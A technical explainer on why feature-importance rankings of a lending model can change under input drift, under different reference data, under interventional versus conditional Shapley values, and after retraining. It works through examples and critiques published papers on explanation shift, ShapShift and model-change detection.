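The 2022 paper claimed that explanation shift could indicate declining accuracy better than the alternatives. In 2023, Mougan and colleagues wrote that their method cannot predict such a decline, because it cannot detect concept drift without true outcomes. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, likewise notes that pure concept drift does not affect the model's behaviour.

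### From California to Puerto Rico

The largest real-world test uses US census data. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. They then applied the same model to 2018 data from California, the other states and Puerto Rico, and trained a separate detector for each place.

California in 2018 was the hardest to tell apart from California in 2014, which makes sense because only time had passed. Puerto Rico was the easiest, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The comparison was repeated for three other predictions. For employment, Puerto Rico was again the easiest to tell apart, and every other state had an AUC below 0.60. For whether someone had moved house in the past year, every other state had an AUC below 0.70.

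In the thesis, Kansas is the furthest from California for commuting, and the main features are place of birth, race and working hours. The 2023 paper reports this result for predicting income instead, so one of the two documents has probably swapped the labels. Both report the same results for employment and moving house.

In their employment test, Mougan and colleagues trained the model once, in California, and never changed it, yet they write that "the model has shifted due to features such as Citizenship or Military Service". A given set of census answers would produce the same prediction in San Juan as in Los Angeles. The two populations differed in how often each set of answers occurred.

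Input drift does not always reorder the features. *FMMO* (2026) describes experiments that added random noise to the inputs of random forests and boosted trees. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, accuracy fell slightly and the SHAP ranking stayed exactly the same. On another dataset, agreement between the old and new rankings fell to 33% for the top three and top five features and to 20% for the top ten. *FMMO* treats the unchanged rankings as a fundamental limitation of SHAP for detecting input drift. They are also expected under the linear formula, because a modest change in spread cannot reverse the order of two features whose importances are far apart.

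### Tracing a change to particular groups of applicants

Once a team knows that the inputs are responsible, it will want to know which applicants to look at. *SHAPSHIFT*, by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan (2026), answers this for a change in the model's average prediction. It starts with a model that is a single decision tree.

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each applicant ends up at a leaf with a fixed prediction. The average prediction is the sum of the leaf predictions, each multiplied by the share of applicants who reach that leaf. That share is a product of conditional probabilities, such as the share of applicants with a credit file times the share of those who have a clean repayment history. If the tree is frozen, its questions and leaf predictions stay the same, so any change in the average prediction must come from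 the conditional probabilities.

When several of these probabilities change together, ShapShift divides the total between them using Shapley values, with the changed probabilities as the players instead of the features. The branching rule shows how this works. Suppose 70% of applicants with a credit file have a good repayment history, and 40% of those without one have a high income. The average score is 0.4 in the first group and −0.2 in the second. With 80% of applicants in the first group, the overall average is 0.28.

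Now the share of applicants with a file falls to 20%, and the share with a high income among those without a file rises to 50%. The overall average falls to 0.08, a drop of 0.20. How much each change contributes depends on which one comes first:

| Order of the changes | Effect of fewer credit files | Effect of higher incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Credit files first | −0.36 | +0.16 |
| Incomes first | −0.24 | +0.04 |
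| Average | −0.30 | +0.10 |

The loss of credit files lowered the average score by 0.30, and higher incomes offset 0.10 of that. The repayment histories of applicants with files did not change, so they did not affect the average.

Bewley and colleagues apply the method to a tree with 12 leaves that predicts house prices in California. The average prediction is $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of the gap comes from differences in two probabilities. Houses in high-income areas are more likely to have over six rooms, and the large houses there are less likely to have more than one bedroom, perhaps because the owners use the other rooms for leisure.

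Most deployed tree models combine many trees, and the probabilities in any one tree don't determine the whole model's average prediction. ShapShift therefore uses the leaves of one tree to divide the applicants into groups, and adds an extra player for any change in the model's average prediction within those groups. This player's share is the "unexplained" part. ShapShift tries every tree and keeps the one that leaves the least unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 31.2% for the worst tree to 0.4% for the best.

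The unexplained part reflects differences between the applicants that the chosen tree's splits are too coarse to capture. An engineer could easily mistake it for a sign that the model has changed, but the model is still frozen.

A neural network has no trees to choose from, so ShapShift grows a new one that divides the applicants into suitable groups. Bewley and colleagues tested all the versions on 250 shifts between pairs of states and years in the US census, using trees with eight leaves. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model but was occasionally much larger.

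These figures are for the average prediction, but a ranking can reverse while the average prediction stays the same. In the original branching example, good and bad repayment histories were equally common, and so were high and low incomes. The average score was therefore zero both when 80% of applicants had a credit file and when 20% did, so ShapShift would have had no change to attribute. The conditional probabilities would still have been informative, because only the share of applicants with a credit file had changed, and that change accounts for the whole reversal.

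## How far does the ranking depend on the reference data and the attribution method?

An attribution compares an applicant's score with the average of a reference group, so a different group can give the same applicant different attributions. The lender's ranking can therefore change when an analyst replaces the reference data, even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Switching attribution methods can also change the ranking.

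### Old or new reference data

Take f = 2x_1 + x_2 again, and suppose each feature is always one unit above or one unit below its mean, with equal chance. The importances are 2 and 1. Then the mean of x_2 rises by 3, while its spread stays the same. The analyst can keep the old reference data or replace them with data on the current applicants:

| | Importance of x_1 | Importance of x_2 |
|---|---|---|
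| Before the rise | 2 | 1 |
| After the rise, old reference data | 2 | 3 |
| After the rise, updated reference data | 2 | 1 |

The new values of x_2 are either 2 or 4 units above the old mean, an average distance of 3, but each is only 1 unit from the new mean. The analyst's choice of reference data therefore determines which feature ranks first. It can also reverse the sign of an attribution. If an applicant's x_2 is 2 units above the old mean, it contributes +2 against the old reference data and −1 against the new.

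In this example, the importance of x_2 against the old reference data stays at 1 until the mean of x_2 has risen by more than one unit. Beyond that point, the importance equals the size of the rise, and x_2 overtakes x_1 once the rise exceeds 2.

Attributions computed with the old reference data show which features have moved scores away from where they used to be, while those computed with updated data show which features separate today's applicants from one another. Fixed reference data also make a rule change easier to detect, because an applicant who applies again with identical details gets identical attributions, apart from sampling error, unless f or the method has changed. With updated reference data, those attributions can change because other people have applied.

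If a team compared each month with the month before, x_2 in the example would have an importance of 3 in the month of the rise and 1 in the next month. The alarm would go off and then clear, even though the applicants changed only once and the model stayed the same.

### One person, several explanations

*Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the reference data can matter for a single borrower. The researchers trained a gradient-boosted model on ten features to predict whether customers would fall behind on their loans. They chose a customer who had defaulted even though the model's prediction was close to the median, and computed SHAP values against three reference groups.

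Monthly income was the most important feature when the customer was compared with all customers or with those who had repaid. These two results were similar because most customers in the data had repaid. When the comparison was with those who had defaulted, income mattered less than how often this customer had been 90 days late and how much of their revolving credit they were using. The attribution for revolving credit also changed sign. Woźnica and colleagues argue that a bank would want the comparison with defaulters, since the bank would be asking why the model did not predict a higher risk for this customer.

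Their second example is a model that predicts a footballer's value. The goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin has a rating of 82 for goalkeeping reflexes. This rating raises his predicted value more than any other feature does when the reference group is all players, most of whom have poor goalkeeping reflexes. It raises his predicted value by less when the group is all goalkeepers, and lowers it when the group is the best goalkeepers. Only the last comparison would help Lodygin see that he should work on his reflexes.

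Attributions can depend on the reference data even when the model is linear, as an example from the same paper shows. The score is 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. According to the paper, one customer's wages raise the score against the whole population and lower it against payers. The printed numbers make this impossible, because the customer's wages are below the average for both defaulters and payers. The description of the data appears to have swapped the labels for wages and savings. If we swap them back, the customer has wages of 40 and savings of 35. Defaulters average 25 in wages and 40 in savings, and payers average 75 and 60. With 80% defaulters in the reference data, wages contribute +8 and savings −6. Against payers alone, wages contribute −58 and savings −17.

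Woźnica and colleagues also altered a heart disease dataset and compared two kinds of curve before and after the change. A partial dependence curve sets one feature to a series of values for everyone in the data and plots the model's average prediction at each value. An accumulated local effects curve is similar, but averages only over people whose own value of the feature is already close to the value being plotted. The altered data looked much like the original when the researchers compared one feature at a time, and the model's predictions moved by only 0.07 on average. However, the partial dependence curve showed a clear trend in one direction with the original data and no trend with the altered data. The accumulated local effects curve also changed considerably.

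This experiment shows that someone who wants a reassuring explanation could get one by choosing the data. It does not measure how often ordinary input drift would distort the curve, because the researchers used a technique designed to distort it. Woźnica and colleagues recommend that auditors specify which data to use, suggest the training data as a good choice, and advise checking the result on other datasets.

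### Two ways to fill in hidden features

Even with the reference data settled, the interventional and conditional versions of v(S) use them differently:

interventional v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over all reference rows

conditional v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over reference rows in which X_S = x_S

Here x_S is the applicant's own values for the known features, and X_rest is the hidden features' values in a reference row. Both versions give the same result if the features are independent. If they are correlated, the known features carry information about the hidden ones, which only the conditional version uses.

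Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example with the model f = x_1. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and x_2 always equals x_1. An applicant with a 1 for both features scores 0.5 above average. The interventional version gives all 0.5 to x_1. In the conditional version, revealing x_2 first shows that x_1 is also 1, so x_2 gets the whole 0.5. If x_1 is revealed first, it gets the whole 0.5 instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores x_2.

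A change in correlation can therefore reorder the conditional ranking of a frozen model. Let f = x_1 + 0.3x_3, where x_1 might be income and x_3 savings. The lender also records rent, x_2, but the model does not use it. All three features are standard normal (mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and savings are independent of the other two. If income and rent have a correlation of ρ, someone who knows only the rent would expect an income of ρx_2. Averaging over the possible orders gives these conditional attributions:

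φ_1 = x_1 − ρx_2/2

φ_2 = ρx_2/2

φ_3 = 0.3x_3

The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.80, which gives these importances:

| Version | Correlation of x_1 and x_2 | x_1 | x_2 (unused) | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 or 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, rent overtakes savings in the conditional ranking, as it does at any correlation above 0.6. A manager reading this ranking might conclude that the model had started to use rent, but changing an applicant's rent would not change the score.

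The conditional ranking changes only if the lender updates the reference data. Income and rent are uncorrelated in the old data, so rent would still have an importance of zero if the lender kept using them.

This distinction also limits a claim in the 2023 paper on explanation shift. Mougan and colleagues consider a linear model with two features that become correlated, although each feature on its own has the same distribution as before. They claim that the distribution of each feature's attributions must change. Their derivation uses conditional values, with the conditional averages based on the new correlation. The printed formulas contain slips, but the conclusion is right for that version. For f = ax_1 + bx_2 with standard normal features, the correct attribution of x_1 is

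φ_1 = ax_1 + (ρ/2)(bx_1 − ax_2)

With a = 2 and b = 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 changes the importances from 1.60 and 0.80 to 1.46 and 1.20.

The claim is false for interventional values. There the attribution of x_1 is a(x_1 − m_1), which has the same distribution as before because x_1 does. Neither importance can change. The two attributions do become correlated with each other, so a detector that looks at them together might notice, but a ranking would not. (The correlation does matter in the paper's experiment with a product of two features, because that model is not linear.)

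### The dispute over which version to use

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. That version is hard to compute, so their software approximated it with the interventional version, assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

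Their argument is causal. A person's income and rent may be linked in the world, but the model receives them as separate inputs, and an engineer could change either one without the other. Because the inputs cause the output, the effect of an input is what happens to the output when someone sets that input to a value and leaves the rest as they were. The interventional version calculates this effect, and it requires no knowledge of how income and rent affect each other outside the computer.

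Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models and found smaller errors for the interventional values. But they measured error as the distance from b_j(x_j − m_j), which is the interventional value, so the experiment shows how far apart the two versions can be but not which is right.

The main objection to interventional values is that they require the model to score people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the software may combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output may be meaningless, but it still counts towards the attribution.

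Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that interventional Shapley values can produce wrong explanations. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features. In a normal point, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five features are close to the opposite value from the rest. They trained an isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding outliers, which classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. The interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers with minimal noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values were wrong much less often. The interventional calculation mixes values close to 0 with values close to 1, which creates new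 outliers.

This objection matters little for a linear model, which applies the same coefficients whether or not a real person could have a given combination of values. It is more serious for forests and neural networks. Input drift could also make the problem worse for a team that keeps its old reference data, because the software would combine new applicants' values with those of a population that no longer resembles them.

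Frye and colleagues also argue that if two models give the same outputs for everyone in the data, their conditional attributions are the same, but their interventional attributions may differ. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. The interventional importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. A company could fine-tune a biased model in this way to make it look fair, since other features can stand in for sex.

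That is a good reason for an auditor to look at conditional values, but a weaker one for a team trying to detect a rule change. Two models that differ only on inputs nobody has submitted yet are still different functions, and the difference will affect decisions if the data drifts toward those inputs. Conditional values computed on the old data would not reveal the difference.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on what the user wants to know. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and they support their argument with two experiments.

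In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from the lending platform LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time, in the order of each ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They acknowledge that this makes sense given the method. In a linear model, the interventional ranking starts with the feature whose replacement changes the output most, while the conditional ranking may lead to replacing a feature that the model does not use.

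In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. That would be useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next. But they got a similar benefit from interventional values when they replaced the lasso with a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

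Frye and colleagues found further evidence that conditional values describe the data. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, mostly other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. These measurements agreed with the conditional values of the original forest.

On this view, interventional values suit the lender's question about whether the decision rule changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends them for debugging, and recommends conditional values for measuring how much a feature helps prediction under the observed distribution. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing conditional values, warns that interventional values can mislead when features are highly dependent. A lender with strongly correlated features and a complex model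 therefore has reason to compute both.

Conditional rankings pose another problem for monitoring because they depend on which columns the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the explanation. It received some of the credit, and the other features became relatively less important. A lender could therefore change its conditional ranking by adding a column to the dashboard.

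Estimating the conditional averages is also difficult. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe a problem with estimating them from matching rows in the data. If an applicant's income, rent and savings are each unique in the dataset, revealing any one of them leaves only that applicant's own row. Whichever feature is revealed first gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives all the features the same attribution. Sampling from an estimated distribution avoids this, but may take 10 to 100 times as much computation as other methods.

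Yeh and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus, and that people can manipulate both versions by changing how the model behaves on unlikely inputs. They propose a compromise, Joint Baseline Shapley, which uses both the model's output and how likely each combination of features is.

### When the software or the method changes

A team that relies on its software's default calculation may switch to a different one without meaning to when it upgrades, and this could change its ranking. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP, the usual software for tree models, offers both an interventional and a "path-dependent" calculation, and that recent releases default to the interventional one.

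The path-dependent calculation uses the proportions of training examples that went down each branch of a tree. Mougan and colleagues used it as their conditional version for tree models. But when Frye and colleagues applied TreeSHAP to the forest that predicted LSD use, the results were closer to the interventional values and gave extra importance to the most predictive feature. Trees tend to split on highly predictive features first, and TreeSHAP gives more importance to features in early splits. It would be safer for the team to record which calculation it used than just "SHAP".

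Some monitoring schemes change method on purpose. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking*, propose one called Drift-Aware Feature Importance (DAFI) for models that manage mobile networks. SHAP is slow, so DAFI uses it only after detecting input drift. The rest of the time, it uses mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which measures how well the splits on a feature separate the classes. It works as follows:

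1. For each feature, measure the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the previous and current training batches.
2. Add up the gaps.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold, compute importance with SHAP. Otherwise, use MDI.
4. Rescale the importances so that they sum to 1.

The last step puts both methods on the same scale but doesn't make their results agree. Belkhiter and colleagues compared them on individual predictions from the same model. For each prediction, they took the top features that together made up 80% of the SHAP total and checked whether MDI produced the same set.

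| Dataset | MDI chose the same top features | MDI also put them in the same order | Computing time saved by DAFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | 27% | 9% | 55% |
| Electricity prices | 56% | 39% | 35% |
| Weather | 50% | 20% | 34% |

For the mobile network, switching from MDI to SHAP would therefore change the order of the top features for about nine out of ten predictions, even with the same model and inputs. Rankings averaged over many predictions might agree more closely, but the paper does not report them.

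Belkhiter and colleagues treat SHAP as the correct answer and report that DAFI agrees with it more often than MDI does. This is expected, because DAFI uses SHAP whenever it detects drift. The comparison also does not test whether the ranking is stable over time, which is what matters for an alarm. If the drift total is just below the threshold on Monday and just above it on Tuesday, Tuesday's ranking could look very different because DAFI has switched methods, and the detected drift would seem to confirm that something important had happened. In their experiments the model was also learning from each new batch, so the inputs, the model and the method could all change at once.

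On the mobile network data, MDI took 9 seconds in total and SHAP took 1,488, so a team could compute MDI for every batch and add SHAP when it detects drift. Comparing each ranking only with earlier rankings from the same method would avoid mistaking a difference between methods for a change in the ranking. If the SHAP ranking looks unusual, the team can run SHAP on a saved batch from before the drift, using the same model and reference data, to see whether the same order appeared then.

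## After retraining, does a new ranking mean a new decision rule?

In the examples so far, the ranking changed although nobody had altered the model. Now suppose the lender's engineer retrained it in February. Two training runs rarely produce exactly the same function, so the rule has almost certainly changed to some degree. The lender needs to know how much the scores have changed, and for whom. The ranking is a poor guide to either, because it can reverse when almost no applicant's score changes and can remain the same even if the scores change completely.

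### Measuring how much the function changed

In their paper on model change, Muschalik and colleagues measure the size of a rule change by the expected discrepancy, the average difference between the outputs of the two versions:

expected discrepancy = average of |f_new(x) − f_old(x)| over the inputs x

Suppose retraining raises the coefficient on income in the lender's linear model from 0.5 to 0.6 and changes nothing else. Each score rises by 0.1 for every thousand of income. With an average income of 40 thousand, the expected discrepancy is 4 points. Income's importance rises from 6 to 7.2, still below the 8 for repayment history, so the ranking does not change.

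The expected discrepancy measures only semantic change, so it is zero for a decision tree that differs from the original only in how its branches are arranged. Muschalik and colleagues note that syntactic change (in how the model represents the function) may be easier to compute, since an engineer can compare two sets of weights without running either model. But two neural networks with very different weights can return the same outputs, so comparing weights can be misleading.

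A discrepancy of zero does not prove that two functions are identical either, because they may disagree about applicants who have not applied yet.

Muschalik and colleagues built a procedure around this measure for models that keep learning as new examples arrive:

1. Monitor the model's accuracy with ADWIN, a standard detector that compares recent results with earlier ones.
2. When ADWIN detects a change, collect the next few hundred labelled examples while the model continues to learn.
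3. Estimate the expected discrepancy between the current model and the last stored version, using examples from both periods.
4. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, report how much each feature's permutation importance has changed, and store the current model as the new reference.

They first tested it on artificial objects with a size, a colour and a shape, each with three possible values. The correct label was "yes" at first for small red objects, and later for medium and large objects of any colour. The two rules disagree about 21 of the 27 possible objects, so a model that learned both perfectly would have an expected discrepancy of 0.78. (The paper gives the theoretical value as 0.7, but its own fractions add up to 21/27.) Over 100 runs with each of three types of model, the measured discrepancy averaged about 0.78.

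The importance of size rose from about 0.15 to 0.44, and that of colour fell from 0.15 to zero. A perfect model would have almost exactly these importances, because shuffling either feature changes the right answer for 4 objects in 27 under the first rule, and shuffling size changes it for 4 in 9 under the second. Being small was necessary for a "yes" under the first rule and rules one out under the second, but the importances don't show this reversal.

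The second test used simulated loan applications with nine features. The first rule for granting a loan depended on age and salary, and the second on age and education level. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, calculated the importances that a perfect model would have under the first rule. The middle column of this table shows those values and the results of the same calculation for the second rule, with five equally common education levels. The right-hand column shows the average importances that Muschalik and colleagues measured for a random forest.

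| Feature | Perfect model, before → after | Random forest, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.47 → 0 | 0.26 → 0.03 |
| Age | 0.34 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.30 |
| Education level | 0 → 0.48 | 0.01 → 0.32 |
| Commission | 0 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.02 |

Neither rule uses commission, but the forest gave it some importance because commission depends on salary in these data. Age became more important even though both rules use the same age bands. Muschalik and colleagues suggest that imperfect training may explain this, but also that a feature's importance can change when the rule changes for other features. The middle column supports the second explanation, since age becomes more important even for a perfect model. So an increase in age's importance doesn't mean that the model treats age differently at any given salary or education level.

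They advise treating changes in importance with caution unless the model is accurate. In the same test, a nearest-neighbour model with 81% accuracy gave importances of 0.07–0.08 to features unrelated to the outcome.

### When the model and the data change together

The procedure compares both versions' outputs on the same examples, but it computes the old model's importances on the old examples and the new model's on the new examples. This made little difference in the two tests because the inputs kept the same distribution. With real applicants, the change in importance would combine the effects of the new model and the new data.

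A running average of importance combines them more thoroughly. Fumagalli and colleagues designed incremental permutation importance (iPFI) for models that learn from every new observation. When applicant t arrives and the outcome is known, the software replaces feature j with a value from an earlier applicant and records how much the current model's error rises. It then updates the importance:

new importance = (1 − α) × previous importance + α × rise in error for applicant t

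The parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old observations lose influence. Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. By their formula α = 2/(N + 1), where N is the window length, these correspond to windows of roughly 2,000 and 200 observations.

Each term in this average comes from testing the model in use at the time on the applicant who had just arrived. Suppose two features have importances of 0.3 and 0.1, and a sudden rule change swaps them. The running averages cross after 693 observations with α = 0.001, and after 69 with α = 0.01. Until the old observations fade, the reported importances mix values from before and after the change, so they don't describe any actual version of the model.

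The crossing could also have another cause. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated two kinds of change: switching the rule that determined the outcomes, and swapping the values of two important features with those of two unimportant ones. A random forest adapted to both. In each case, the charts show the old leading features falling and others taking their place, so someone who saw only the charts could not tell whether the outcome rule or the input columns had changed.

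The reference data matter here too. The researchers swapped features partway through a dataset of electricity prices. Drawing replacement values evenly from the whole history then distorted the importances, because many of those values came from before the swap. Drawing mostly from recent observations gave results close to those of a full recalculation at regular intervals.

*Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, a 2024 workshop paper by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, extends the running average to other explanation methods, including partial dependence curves. It also describes recomputing the current model's importances over all the stored data at every step. This alternative takes more computation and would remove the old models from the average, but not the old data.

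If a team computes both versions' importances on the same data, only the model can be responsible for a difference, apart from sampling error. Fumagalli and colleagues prove a limit on how large the difference can be. For any feature j,

change in importance of j ≤ output gap on real inputs + output gap on inputs with j shuffled

where each gap is the average absolute difference between the two versions' outputs. The reason is simple. Permutation importance is one average error minus another, and replacing the old model with the new one cannot change an error by more than the difference between their outputs.

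So on fixed data, with the same method, a new ranking means a new function. But the second gap involves combinations of features that the shuffling created, so the two versions might disagree only about those and give every real applicant nearly the same score.

### A new ranking with almost the same scores

Suppose x_1 is an applicant's declared income and x_2 is the money paid into the applicant's bank account, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The old model is f = x_1 and the retrained model is f = x_2.

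The interventional ranking reverses. If both features are normally distributed, the importance of income falls from 0.80 to 0 and the importance of deposits rises from 0 to 0.80. With the old importances as the baseline, Amazon's formula gives an NDCG of 0.63, which triggers an alert because it is well below the threshold.

The scores have barely changed. The difference between the two versions' outputs is x_2 − x_1, and its variance is

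1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02

so its standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 1 for the scores themselves. The expected discrepancy is 0.11. A few applicants near the cut-off for approval would get a different decision, and almost everyone else would get the same one.

Yet the rule did change, and the difference could matter later. Suppose the lender begins to attract people who are paid in cash or use several banks, and the correlation between income and deposits falls to 0. The difference between the two then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the expected discrepancy is 1.13. Someone with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = −1 would score 1 under the old model and −1 under the new one. In the current data, a gap that large between income and deposits would be 14 standard deviations from the average, so a test on current applicants would never include such a person.

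The limit on changes in importance shows where the old and new models disagree. If the true outcome is x_1, the permutation importance of income falls from 1.13 to 0. The output gap between the models is 0.11 on real inputs and 1.13 when income is shuffled. Nearly all of the change in importance therefore comes from pairing one person's income with another person's deposits.

Conditional Shapley values change much less after the retraining, because each feature gets credit for what it reveals about the other. Before retraining, the importances are 0.41 for income and 0.39 for deposits. Afterwards the two values are swapped, which gives an NDCG of 0.99. The conditional ranking thus avoids raising an alarm about a change that hardly affects current applicants, but it also gives little warning of the problems that would follow if the correlation broke down.

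Another way to reveal the change is to ask what a rejected applicant would need to do differently under each version of the model. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* that an updated model may give the same predictions as the old one on every test example, but for different reasons. They propose comparing the two versions' counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to someone's features that would alter the decision.

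For a linear model with a cut-off, the shortest route to approval is perpendicular to the boundary between rejection and approval. Artelt and colleagues prove that the angle between the old and new routes equals the angle between the old and new coefficient vectors. If the cut-off is 0, an applicant with −0.5 on both features needs to raise declared income by 0.5 under the old model, and deposits by 0.5 under the new one. The two routes are at right angles, although both models give the applicant a score of −0.5.

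### Many models fit the data about equally well

A retrained model can switch from income to deposits even if nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the true outcome is income, x_1, plus random noise with variance 1. A model that uses only income has a mean squared error of 1, and one that uses only deposits has a mean squared error of 1.02. The lender would need about 800 test applicants for that gap to reach two standard errors. With fewer, the deposits model could easily score better by chance.

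In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed studying all the models that fit about equally well. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that permutation importance estimates what that paper calls "model reliance", a single model's reliance on a feature. Model class reliance is the range of this reliance among all models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best.

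In the income example, linear models with a mean squared error of at most 1.02 can have a coefficient on income anywhere from about 0 to about 2. At the upper end, a coefficient of about −1 on deposits compensates. Income's importance, measured as mean absolute attribution, can therefore range from 0 to 1.6 without a noticeable loss of accuracy. If January's and February's models are both within this error limit, their rankings can differ even though neither fits the data noticeably better.

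D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave very differently once the inputs change, as the income and deposit models do when the correlation falls. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by measuring a feature's importance across all the good models for many resampled versions of the data. The result is a distribution of importances instead of a single number from whichever model the lender happened to train.

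The random seed alone can determine which of these models a training run produces. It is the number that sets the random choices made in training, such as which rows each tree uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They define the three properties as follows:

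- It is faithful if it reflects the model that it describes.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof is short. If two features are interchangeable, some good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A faithful and complete ranking must therefore order them differently for different models, so it cannot be stable.

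Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this check cannot show whether the assumptions fit real models. The central theorem assumes only that good models with opposite rankings exist. Several of their numerical results also assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how much the model uses it, for example how many times the model's trees split on that feature. Their "coin flip" applies to two interchangeable features. If one is slightly more informative, it will rank first more than half the time.

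In other studies, stability varies greatly between models and datasets. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features over 190 pairs of seeds. The average rank correlation was 0.92 for a linear model and between 0.76 and 0.79 for tree ensembles, mainly because the many features with almost no importance swapped ranks. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), the average correlation on elite football data was 0.99 for a random forest and 0.91 for a neural network.

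The choice of model can matter more than these correlations suggest. In the freight study, the rankings from different types of model had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 because every model gave most features little importance. But their top-five lists had an average overlap of only 0.44 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either), or roughly three features in common. One pair had only one top-five feature in common, although all the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of one another.

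Some apparent disagreement between seeds may come from the explanation software. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses credit data to illustrate explanation multiplicity, the tendency of repeated runs of the software to give different answers. For a neural network, the leading feature for a given borrower differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons with one sampling method and 32% with another. On two other datasets, the usual leading feature came first in 96–97% of runs. A team that wants to measure the effect of the seed should therefore explain one model several times first, to see how much the answers vary without retraining.

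*Local MDI+* (2025) proposes a steadier measure for tree models. Across five random forests trained with different seeds, it picked fewer distinct top features than competing methods. But a stable ranking isn't necessarily accurate, since a program that always ranked the features alphabetically would also be perfectly stable. Caraker and colleagues average the importances over at least 25 models trained with different seeds, which they report brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Interchangeable features then come out tied, so the ranking no longer orders every pair of features. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while the lender scores applicants with just one of those models, which may rely heavily on a feature that the others mostly ignore.

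Retraining with several seeds still helps interpret an alarm. If the lender trains five or more models on January's data and income overtakes repayment history in some of them, February's swap could have happened without new data. February's model may still be a different function from the one it replaced, but the swap would not be evidence that the lender's customers had changed.

### The same ranking with very different scores

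Suppose retraining changes the model from f = 2x_1 + x_2 to f = −2x_1 + x_2, and both features have a mean of 0 and a mean absolute deviation of 1. The importances stay at 2 and 1 because the formula ignores the sign of each coefficient. But the two versions' outputs differ by 4|x_1|, which averages 4. For an applicant with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1, the score falls from 3 to −1.

No alarm based on mean absolute attributions can detect this, whether it compares their order or their sizes. Comparing the full distributions may not help either. If x_1 is symmetric around its mean and independent of x_2, then 2x_1 and −2x_1 have the same distribution, and the attributions together look the same as before. A plot of each applicant's attribution against the value of x_1 would show the reversal, since the line would slope down instead of up.

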